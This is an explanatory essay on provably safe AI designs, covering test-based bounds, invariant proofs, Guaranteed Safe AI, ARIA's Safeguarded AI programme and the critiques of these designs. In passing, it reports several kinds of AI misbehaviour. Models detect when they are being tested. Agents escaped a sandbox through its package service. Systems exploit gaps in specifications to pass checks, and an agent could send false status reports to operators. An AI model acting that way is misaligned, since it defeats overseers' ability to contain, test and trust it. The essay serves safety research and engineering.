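# Provably safe designs for advanced AI agents and how they fail

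## What does it mean to prove that an AI agent is safe?

Research on provable safety aims to give an AI system a mathematical guarantee that its behaviour will stay within stated limits. Developers usually judge AI systems by testing them, but tests miss problems. A proof, where one exists, also covers situations that nobody tested. Researchers have proposed several designs that would make such proofs possible. Some pair the AI system with a mathematical model of its surroundings, some make it cautious when it is unsure, some aim to make it accept being switched off, and some require a proof before each action. All of them depend on conditions that the proof does not establish.

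An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to reach a goal and can affect the world through them. Many current agents are built around a large language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes these as systems in which the model selects and sequences software tool calls, sub-tasks or robot movements. It notes that some of the effects, such as a wrong medication recommendation or an unauthorised payment, may be irreversible. An agent's *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. Unlike a thermostat's policy, which fits on one line, a language model's policy consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the rule directly from them.

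A *safety specification* is a precise, checkable statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, such as "the car never exceeds 50 km/h" rather than "the car drives sensibly". A *world model* is a mathematical description of what the agent's actions can bring about. Most harms are outcomes, which the agent's output alone doesn't determine. For example, whether a prescribed dose is dangerous also depends on the patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is relative to the model because the verifier compares pieces of mathematics with one another and has no access to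 the world.

A *proof* is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. If every step is written in a formal language, a small program called a *proof checker* can confirm that each one is valid. Lean, a language mathematicians and programmers use to write such proofs, includes a proof checker. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but the checker only applies fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof.

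### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a company runs an agent through 3,000 tests and sees no failure. Each test shows only that the agent behaved acceptably on that occasion. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why these results do not prove that the agent is safe. (In logicians' notation, a $\Pi_1$ statement is a claim about all cases, and a $\Sigma_1$ statement is a claim that some case exists.) A single harmful run refutes the claim that the agent is safe, but the claim covers every input and every length of run, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it. Real computers are finite, but that hardly helps, because a machine with $n$ bits of memory has up to $2^n$ states, far too many to check.

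Two assumptions turn the record into a bound on probability. Let the tests be independent of one another, and let each have the same unknown chance $p$ of failure. The chance of 3,000 clean results is then $(1-p)^{3000}$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

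The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, since a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. The same formula is familiar in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for side effects that no patient in a small trial has shown. Drug-safety staff use the shortcut $3/n$, which gives nearly the same number, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that an unobserved side effect may still exist. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to AI and finds that a bound of 0.1% requires about 2,995 clean trials.

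That may be good enough for a spelling assistant, but an agent that makes a million payments a year could still get a thousand of them wrong. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

In practice, tests are often not independent, because test writers produce many variants of one template. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group of related tests and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to roughly 880 independent tests, and the bound loosens to about 0.34%.

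The bound also applies only to situations like those in the tests. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking tests to real use, a clean record puts no upper limit on failures in deployment, since they may all occur in situations that the tests almost never sampled. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing its test driver. That record no longer predicts how safe such cars are once other motorists start to drive more aggressively around them.

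An agent can make a test less like real use by recognising it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, against 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the paper finds that suspicion has no systematic influence on outcomes. Testers can at least make tests more like real use. For GPT-5.2, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports rates of test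 awareness in simulated deployments within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, much closer than in most traditional tests.

Another way to bound a probability is to calculate it. If each of two sensors fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to agents in small grid worlds. Its software uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. A calculated bound can cover events too rare to wait for in tests, but it is only as good as the model. If fog can blind both sensors at once, their failures are not independent, and the one-in-a-million bound no longer holds.

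A proof that covers every case gives a guarantee that is not probabilistic. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the set of situations each one covers: the inputs someone tested, an assumed distribution of inputs, or every action the agent could take.

### A proof that a tank never overflows

A controller fills a tank that holds up to 10 units of water. At each step it may request 0, 1 or 2 units, while people downstream draw some water off. A short program between the controller and the valve, called the guard, adds the request to the current level. If the sum is at most 10, the guard lets the requested water in. Otherwise, it lets none in.

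Write $L_t$ for the level at step $t$, $a_t$ for the request and $d_t$ for the amount drawn off, which is never negative. The tank starts empty, so $L_0 = 0$. The world model is

$$L_{t+1} = \begin{cases} L_t + a_t - d_t & \text{if } L_t + a_t \le 10,\\ L_t - d_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the safety specification is that $L_t \le 10$ at every step. At level 9, for instance, a request for 2 units would make 11, so the guard refuses it. A request for 1 unit goes through and fills the tank to the brim.

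Over just 20 steps the controller can make $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences of requests. Induction covers all of them, and runs of any length. The tank starts empty, so the level is at most 10 at the start. Now suppose the level is at most 10 at some step $t$. If the guard lets the request through, then $L_t + a_t \le 10$, because the guard tested that condition, and drawing water off cannot raise the level. If the guard blocks the request, nothing enters, and the next level is no higher than the present one. In both cases $L_{t+1} \le 10$, so the level never exceeds 10.

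Safety proofs commonly have this shape, which Kang and Kim break into three parts: a property, called an invariant, holds in every initial state, every step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. For the tank, the invariant is the specification itself, but often it has to be stronger. If water took one step to travel down a pipe, a level of at most 10 at one step would no longer guarantee a level of at most 10 at the next, because a full tank might have 2 more units on the way. The prover would then need the invariant "the level plus the water in the pipe is at most 10", and the guard would have to test that sum.

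The proof does not depend on how the controller picks its requests, so it holds whether they come from a fixed timetable, a neural network or a human saboteur. Moon and Varshney base their guarantee for software agents on the same property, treating the agent as an arbitrary function from the history so far to the next action.

Guards of this sort exist for learning systems too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a simulated water tank whose guard was generated by a computer from the specification in under a second. Learning programs trained with the guard reached the best policy considerably faster than those trained without it.

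### How a correct proof can fail to protect anyone

The tank proof contains no mistakes, but the floor may still get wet, because five conditions besides the proof have to hold. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) formally defines two of them, fidelity and adequacy.

*Fidelity* is the condition that the model remains a true description of the world while the agent acts. Suppose that sediment has settled at the bottom of the real tank, so it holds only 8 units. The guard lets the level rise to 9 and the tank overflows, even though the proof is still valid. A gauge that reads one unit low would also cause an overflow, and so would rain. The tank may have held 10 units when an engineer measured it, so a model that was true at first can become false.

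Even with a perfect model, proving that the tank never overflows may not give people the protection they want. *Adequacy* is the condition that meeting the written specification is enough for that protection. A controller that always requests 0 units satisfies $L_t \le 10$, but the tank runs dry and the houses downstream lose their water. The 2017 work on shielding used a fuller specification, which required that the tank neither overflow nor run dry and that the inflow switch stay in one position for at least three steps. Somebody has to think of such requirements, because they can't be derived from the mathematics. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents, conclude that specification is the bottleneck of the whole enterprise.

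*Complete mediation*, a principle from computer security, requires that the agent can affect what is protected only through the checked channel. If the controller can also open a second valve that bypasses the guard, the proof covers only the first valve, and water comes in through the second. Real systems have such bypasses. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment through the service that supplied it with software packages, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested that environment, but nobody had a proof about it. Kang and Kim add that a proof based on the testers' understanding of the package service would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

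The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but has not itself been proved correct. For the tank, it includes the hardware, the proof checker and the compiler, which translates the guard's source code into machine instructions. If the compiler wrongly removes the comparison with 10 as redundant, the guard refuses nothing. Proof checkers have faults as well. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies something false. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a July repair to a fault that let a malicious program get the checker to accept a proof of any statement. Lean also records another case in which an independently written checker accepted the bogus proof too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsense file that Lean displayed as a checked proof of the theorem because of a fault in how Lean splits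 up text, outside the checker itself. All these cases involved input that exploited a fault, and none shows that an honestly written proof was wrong. They matter more when the proofs come from the agent that the checker is meant to restrain.

The remaining problem is the *implementation gap*, the difference between the idealised agent in a theorem and the system that someone trains or builds. The controller in the proof makes one request per step, but suppose the installed one sends requests as fast as its network connection allows. At level 9, two requests for 1 unit each arrive before the gauge updates. The guard checks each against a level of 9 and lets both through, so the tank receives 11 units. The gap would be even wider without a guard. If an engineer proved that one controller never requests too much, and then installed a neural network trained to imitate it, the proof would not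 cover the network.

### Motives and machinery

The tank proof concerns the machinery around the agent, but other theorems concern the agent's motives. They show, for example, that an agent of a certain design has no incentive to resist being switched off, or that it will hold back when it is unsure what people want. A controller proved to have no tendency to flood the floor would be harmless at the second valve as well as the first, and it might avoid harms that nobody had thought to write down. But the proof needs an exact description of how the agent chooses, and a trained network may have little in common with that description. Moon and Varshney argue more broadly that no method acting on the AI model itself can give a guarantee for every case, because each relies on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. That is a reasonable judgement about today's trained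 models, but it does not affect the theorems about idealised agents, where the motives are part of the premises.

Proofs about machinery avoid the problem by making no assumption about motives. Ciliberto and colleagues never look inside the agent. Such proofs cover a narrower subject, however. Moon and Varshney's guarantee extends to payments, file operations and network connections, which software can recognise as they happen, but not to truthfulness or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. The guarantee also weakens as the list of permitted actions grows more general. An agent that may run any command is like a tank controller with a valve of every size. The tank's guard can measure each unit of water that the controller requests, but it cannot detect a false status report that leads an operator to open the bypass valve by hand.

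## How would a world model, a specification and a verifier make an AI system safe?

The tank's guard worked because someone had described how the tank behaves, defined what counts as an overflow, and proved that the described behavior never leads to one. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and other researchers proposed building the same three parts around AI systems in general. They called this approach Guaranteed Safe AI, and they define such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier jointly produce. When nobody knows which model or specification is right, developers may use a set of them or a probability distribution over them.

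Several of the authors had reached similar ideas separately. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-author Ben Goldhaber recalls that Dalrymple, Tegmark and Bengio noticed the overlap at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Nora Ammann, another co-author, compares the goal to progress in bridge engineering. By her account, roughly a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while engineers can now state how likely a particular bridge is to fail under a particular load.

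### One action on its way through the system

Suppose an agent runs a large battery connected to a power cable that can carry 100 megawatts. The agent proposes to feed in 30 megawatts for the next 15 minutes. The proposal goes to the verifier before the battery does anything.

The world model describes the rest of the load on the cable. It gives a probability of at most one in a million that the other suppliers together contribute more than 75 megawatts in any quarter-hour. The specification requires that the probability of an overload in any quarter-hour be no higher than one in a million. The verifier adds the plan's 30 megawatts to the other suppliers' 75, gets 105, and rejects the plan. The agent tries again with 20 megawatts. The sum is now 95, so the cable can overload only if the other suppliers exceed 75. That is unlikely enough to meet the specification, so the verifier issues a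 certificate. A *gatekeeper*, the only component that can command the battery, then carries out the plan. If the agent never finds an acceptable plan, the gatekeeper leaves the battery idle, which the same calculation shows to be safe.

The 30-megawatt plan might have been harmless, since the other suppliers may have been contributing only 40 megawatts at the time. A sound verifier rejects any plan it cannot certify, so a crude model makes the agent less useful. If the model included a live reading of the load, the verifier would approve more plans.

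The specification can refer only to what the world model contains, so if the model has no variable for the cable's temperature, nobody can write a rule against overheating. Ammann also advises thinking of the world model as separate from the AI system. This separation matters in the battery example because a verifier that relied on the agent's own forecasts would approve the agent's 30 megawatts if the agent forecast 40 from the other suppliers.

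Developers can also use the three parts to prove once, in advance, that an entire policy is safe. If the policy is a large neural network, checking each action is easier, because the verifier has to analyse only the proposed action. Goldhaber expects guarantees of this kind in specific areas, such as power infrastructure.

### Better and worse versions of each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. Their scale for world models has six levels.

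| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
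| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No particular model. The guarantee has to hold in every possible world |

The battery's model would belong at level 3, because an electrical engineer could check all of it. Most guarantees about outcomes cannot meet level 5, because even an idle battery causes a disaster in some conceivable world.

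The scale for specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that captures everything people might want in every context. A limit on the load of one cable is far below level 7, but it may be enough for a battery. The scale for verifiers runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Testing methods are at the lower end, and formal proofs and proved bounds are at the upper end. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires all three parts, so it excludes a system at level 0 on any of the three scales. It also excludes a system whose developers ran tests but derived no bound from them.

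A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A flawless proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only that the harm never occurs in the simulator. Predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety either, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes from a survey of 163 works. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates, and lead to an unsafe decision.

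Level 3 models take experts a long time to write, so some researchers want agents to learn models that a verifier can still analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model from experience while building a simpler symbolic version of it for proofs. The proposal relies on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that such a simplification introduces. A short calculation shows how much this error matters.

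### What a small error in the model does to the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that is proved safe in a model that is slightly wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, at any step, that the real world departs from the model, given that it has matched the model so far. While the two agree, the proof applies and the policy is safe. The chance of completing one step without a departure is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the chance of completing two is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and over $n$ steps

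$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only about a 37% guarantee of safety over a thousand steps. An agent that acts once a second takes that many steps in under 17 minutes. A 99% guarantee over the same run would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

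The result is a lower bound, and the actual chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors do no damage. If the other suppliers reach 76 megawatts while the battery is idle, the model is wrong but the cable is fine. The proof doesn't account for this, so the developers would have to show which errors are harmless to claim more than 37%.

They can also make errors rarer. A model that predicts a wide range, such as "between 0 and 75 megawatts", is wrong less often than one that predicts exactly 52, though the verifier will then refuse more plans. Bengio's version of the approach replaces the single model with a probability distribution over many. Another remedy is to watch for departures from the model while the agent runs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, and systems with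 a backup controller standing ready. That helps if the departure becomes visible before it does damage.

Engineers may have measured $\varepsilon$ during ordinary operation, but an agent that searches through thousands of unusual plans can end up in situations where the model is much less accurate.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

Eight months before the joint paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a version that builds the check into computer hardware. An AI system first discovers how to do a task. It or another system then writes that knowledge as ordinary code, with a formal proof that the code meets a specification. The hardware checks the proof before running the program, and does not run any program without one. The computer scientist George Necula introduced such *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s to prove much simpler properties.

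Devices would be subject to similar checks. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provable contract* for secure hardware that tests whether an action complies with a formal specification before a device carries it out. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. The AI program for biochemical design would produce only molecules with a proof of safety, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require their own proof. The group would have to get past all of these checks.

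Some checks are much harder than others. Hardware can verify a cryptographic signature without any information about biology, but proving that a molecule is safe for humans requires a world model of the human body.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They hope that other AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as readable code, using tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. This is one of the plan's less developed parts, and the paper lists automating such extraction as an open challenge. The plan also needs complete mediation worldwide, meaning that every powerful chip must check every program before running it. This would require a global hardware standard, because anyone with a powerful chip that skips the check could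 run whatever they liked.

In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they reason, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI system may well find it. Tests that screen for known dangers are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Ammann adds in the podcast that a powerful AI system will probably change the world enough to create situations that no tester foresaw.

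If a computer's states and rules are fully described and no proof of its safety exists, it must have a flaw, because otherwise checking every state would prove it safe. In practice, people know only that they haven't found a proof, and the system may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people without a proof have to act on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

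That is a good reason to want proofs, but evidence is still necessary. The paper describes violations of a contract as "provably physically impossible", yet a proof can rule out only the attacks covered by its model of the hardware. An attacker might use heat, radiation or a method nobody has considered. Tegmark and Omohundro include among the unsolved problems a proof that every physically possible attack will be detected. Until someone solves it, confidence in the chip will rest on measurement and testing.

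### Britain's attempt to build a gatekeeper

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Some teams would develop tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that could use those tools, and other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

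ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the track was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, and when a colleague suggested stopping at once, ARIA did.

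ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main field of application. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than open access to a general-purpose chat system. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful purposes.) Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

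Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 confirms that the £18 million went to the tools. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would help society withstand the effects of AI instead. The current call for proposals, on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, asks for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each finished system.

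These events leave open whether a gatekeeper would work, because the teams in the cancelled track had been paid only to write full proposals and there was no general-purpose gatekeeper to test. They do show how much the plan depended on AI companies and governments accepting a restriction, and how quickly its sponsor stopped counting on that. The guarantee in the original plan covered what an agent does, whereas the new one covers software that agents help to write. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading example in 2025, can keep out human or artificial intruders, but it doesn't restrain an agent that already has permission to be inside.

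### The price of a proof

Critics of formal proof have long objected that it takes too much effort. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the proof of seL4, the small core of an operating system, had taken about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Ammann acknowledges that formal proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) notes that verified software is used in cryptography, operating systems and compilers, but is rare elsewhere because of the effort it requires.

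Almost all the effort goes into finding proofs rather than checking them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take two values, there would be $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of length 40. Splitting the task into two independent halves of length 20 leaves $2^{20} + 2^{20}$, or about 2.1 million, strings to search. Good provers, human or artificial, avoid most of the search by finding intermediate statements that split a proof into shorter parts.

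AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project in 2024 to put the proof into computer-checkable form. He had a five-year grant, and people expected the work to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of its model Claude finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after they were given software that recorded which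 statements depended on which, so that many agents could work on separate pieces.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the grant holder's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result and everything about what formalisation can now do. The second part of that view matters for the objection about cost. Not every project needs a company's resources, either. Anthropic's researchers formalised another substantial result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days using three personal subscriptions.

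Progress has been fast on verifying programs as well as on proving theorems. Yao gave AI models 423 specifications and asked for code and a Lean proof that the code was correct. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of them when allowed up to 50 attempts to write, check and revise. The tasks are smaller than real software, and Yao calls for harder ones drawn from modern code.

The evidence is thinnest for the systems the framework was designed for. Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow, but nobody has written a proof for a new power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann warns that a direct proof about such a system may be infeasible, and puts more hope in *certificates*. One type, the barrier function, expresses an invariant by assigning a number to every state of the system. Every starting state gets zero or less, every unsafe state gets more than zero, and no step leads from zero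 or less to more than zero. For the water tank, the level minus 10 would work. For a power grid, a second neural network could learn the function. Training may need a great deal of computing power, but a checker can confirm the three conditions with far less.

### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, producing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they regarded the last two as the hard ones. AI now does much of that work, at least for small programs, which leaves writing the specification. They wanted people to keep control of that step, with AI's help.

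In the Fermat project, humans wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's technical account. Nobody has to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result, but that one line has to be right, so a program confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library.

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement mathematicians have agreed on for centuries, software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of customers, and specifies that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, just as a controller that never requested water satisfied the limit on the tank. The AI system can prove that the program meets the specification, and the checker will accept the proof. The specification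 should also have required the output to contain the same customers as the input. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests. That is true when checking the code against the specification, but a system that looks for the easiest way to pass will still exploit a missing requirement.

People who wrote proofs by hand spent years working with the specification and had many chances to notice gaps in it. Automation removes those chances. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. People outside the company that produced a proof also need a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

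Some of the remaining work is not technical. In the battery example, an AI system could find the proof in a moment, but engineers would have to measure the load to justify the figure of 75 megawatts, and someone with the authority would have to decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected could take part in such decisions. An engineer can look up a cable's rated limit, but critics of the framework doubt that anyone can describe people, societies and the ways of harming them with comparable precision.

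## Can the world and the meaning of harm be written down accurately enough?

A guarantee about what an agent does to people needs an accurate description of the world and a usable definition of harm. In 2024, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds each argued that researchers will not have these soon for the threats that matter most. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can yet turn a human body or a public debate into such a system. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case from experience with software testing in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Steve Omohundro joined the debate in comments.

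Hatfield-Dodds warns of substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Guaranteed Safe AI tries to close the gap with reality by using a world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather spend the time asking directly which threats are worrying and why they would or would not occur.

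One objection in the talk is that verification tools cannot cope with the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann largely agrees, but the framework checks the AI system's outputs, not its inner workings. The dispute is therefore about the world model and the specification.

### What the proof about a Mars lander left out

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Companies have also invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal methods on some components, but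 no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Dickson expects guarantees, at best, about rough approximations of the world over short periods. Dickson also reads the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. That fits some of Tegmark and Omohundro's wording, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to set a maximum probability of harm, as in the battery example. Dickson would reply that a guarantee is of little use if it still allows a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen. A bound of one in a million would be useful, but it requires a far more accurate model.

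### Models that leave the unknown open

A model can be true without being exact, like the forecast of "between 0 and 75 megawatts" for the battery's cable. Ammann wants world models of this kind, called *sound overapproximations*. They include every outcome that can happen, and usually many that cannot.

Such a model can represent people as a set of possible behaviours. Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a worker. The model allows any movement by the worker at up to 3 metres per second, rather than predicting where they will go. The robot needs one second to stop and rolls 1 metre in that time, so the gap can shrink by at most 3 + 1 = 4 metres. If the robot brakes while the worker is more than 4 metres away, it will stop before they can meet. The proof covers a worker who stumbles, turns back or runs straight at the robot, but it fails if someone sprints at 6 metres per second.

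The same approach works for probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Suppose the robot meets a worker on somewhere between 1% and 5% of trips, and its brakes fail in at most one such meeting in 1,000. The verifier assumes the worst case and multiplies 0.05 by 0.001 to get an upper bound of one failure in 20,000 trips. Uncertainty about how often the robot meets a worker makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it.

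This partly answers Dickson's objection that a proof needs detailed measurements of the world's starting state, which are often the most expensive part of modelling. The robot needs to know only how far away the worker is. Guarantees that cover only a short time can also be enough. Ammann describes a design with a cautious backup controller, in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. For the robot, this means checking before each move that it could still stop in time afterwards.

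In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Such models are hard to build because, as with the battery, a looser model means fewer approved plans, and a model in which anything can happen is sound but useless. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring the system for surprises would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can check whether the model still holds.

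### Proving that a program harms no other computer

Software should be the easiest case, because its rules are known exactly. A prover can show that a program never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors against each other. It is harder to prove that the program will not damage any other computer on the internet. An old database server somewhere may have an undiscovered fault that makes it crash after a certain sequence of ordinary requests, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

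Write $\text{Safe}(s,m)$ for the statement that server $s$ survives the sequence of messages $m$, and let $M$ be the set of sequences that the program can send. The specification then says

$$\text{for every server } s \text{ and every } m \text{ in } M:\ \text{Safe}(s,m).$$

To prove this, one would need the code of every server the program might reach, including the faults.

Omohundro replies to objections of this sort that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. In this case, the developers of the server receiving the messages have its code and can try to prove that it survives every possible message. If they succeed, nobody needs a proof about the senders. Ammann expects AI to make it affordable to rewrite critical software in this way.

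The reply covers only rewritten servers. Old ones remain exposed, and Omohundro accepts that the transition could be dangerous. A gatekeeper could let the program contact only verified servers, but this would cut it off from most of the internet. Neither measure would prevent harm done through a server that works perfectly, such as when it processes a valid order to pay a fraudster.

### Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless

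DNA synthesis machines are already on sale and could be used to make a dangerous virus. A proof that a sequence is harmless would prevent this, but Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. Simulating all of the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for one year would take about $10^{18}$ times as much simulated cell time, even if human cells were equally simple. We also lack the data for such a simulation. In 2024 Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal would require something like a thousand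 years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that no such prediction was intended. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more practical, but narrower than the 2023 paper, which proposed that AI design programs produce only molecules with a proof of safety. The critics therefore had some reason to read it as they did. The list covers sequences that experts have already judged, so the board would still have to judge a new drug without any help from the proof.

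Ammann offers a way to deal with new sequences. A virus must enter a human cell to infect anyone, so one could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair lets the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, for example, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, instead of trillions of cells. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

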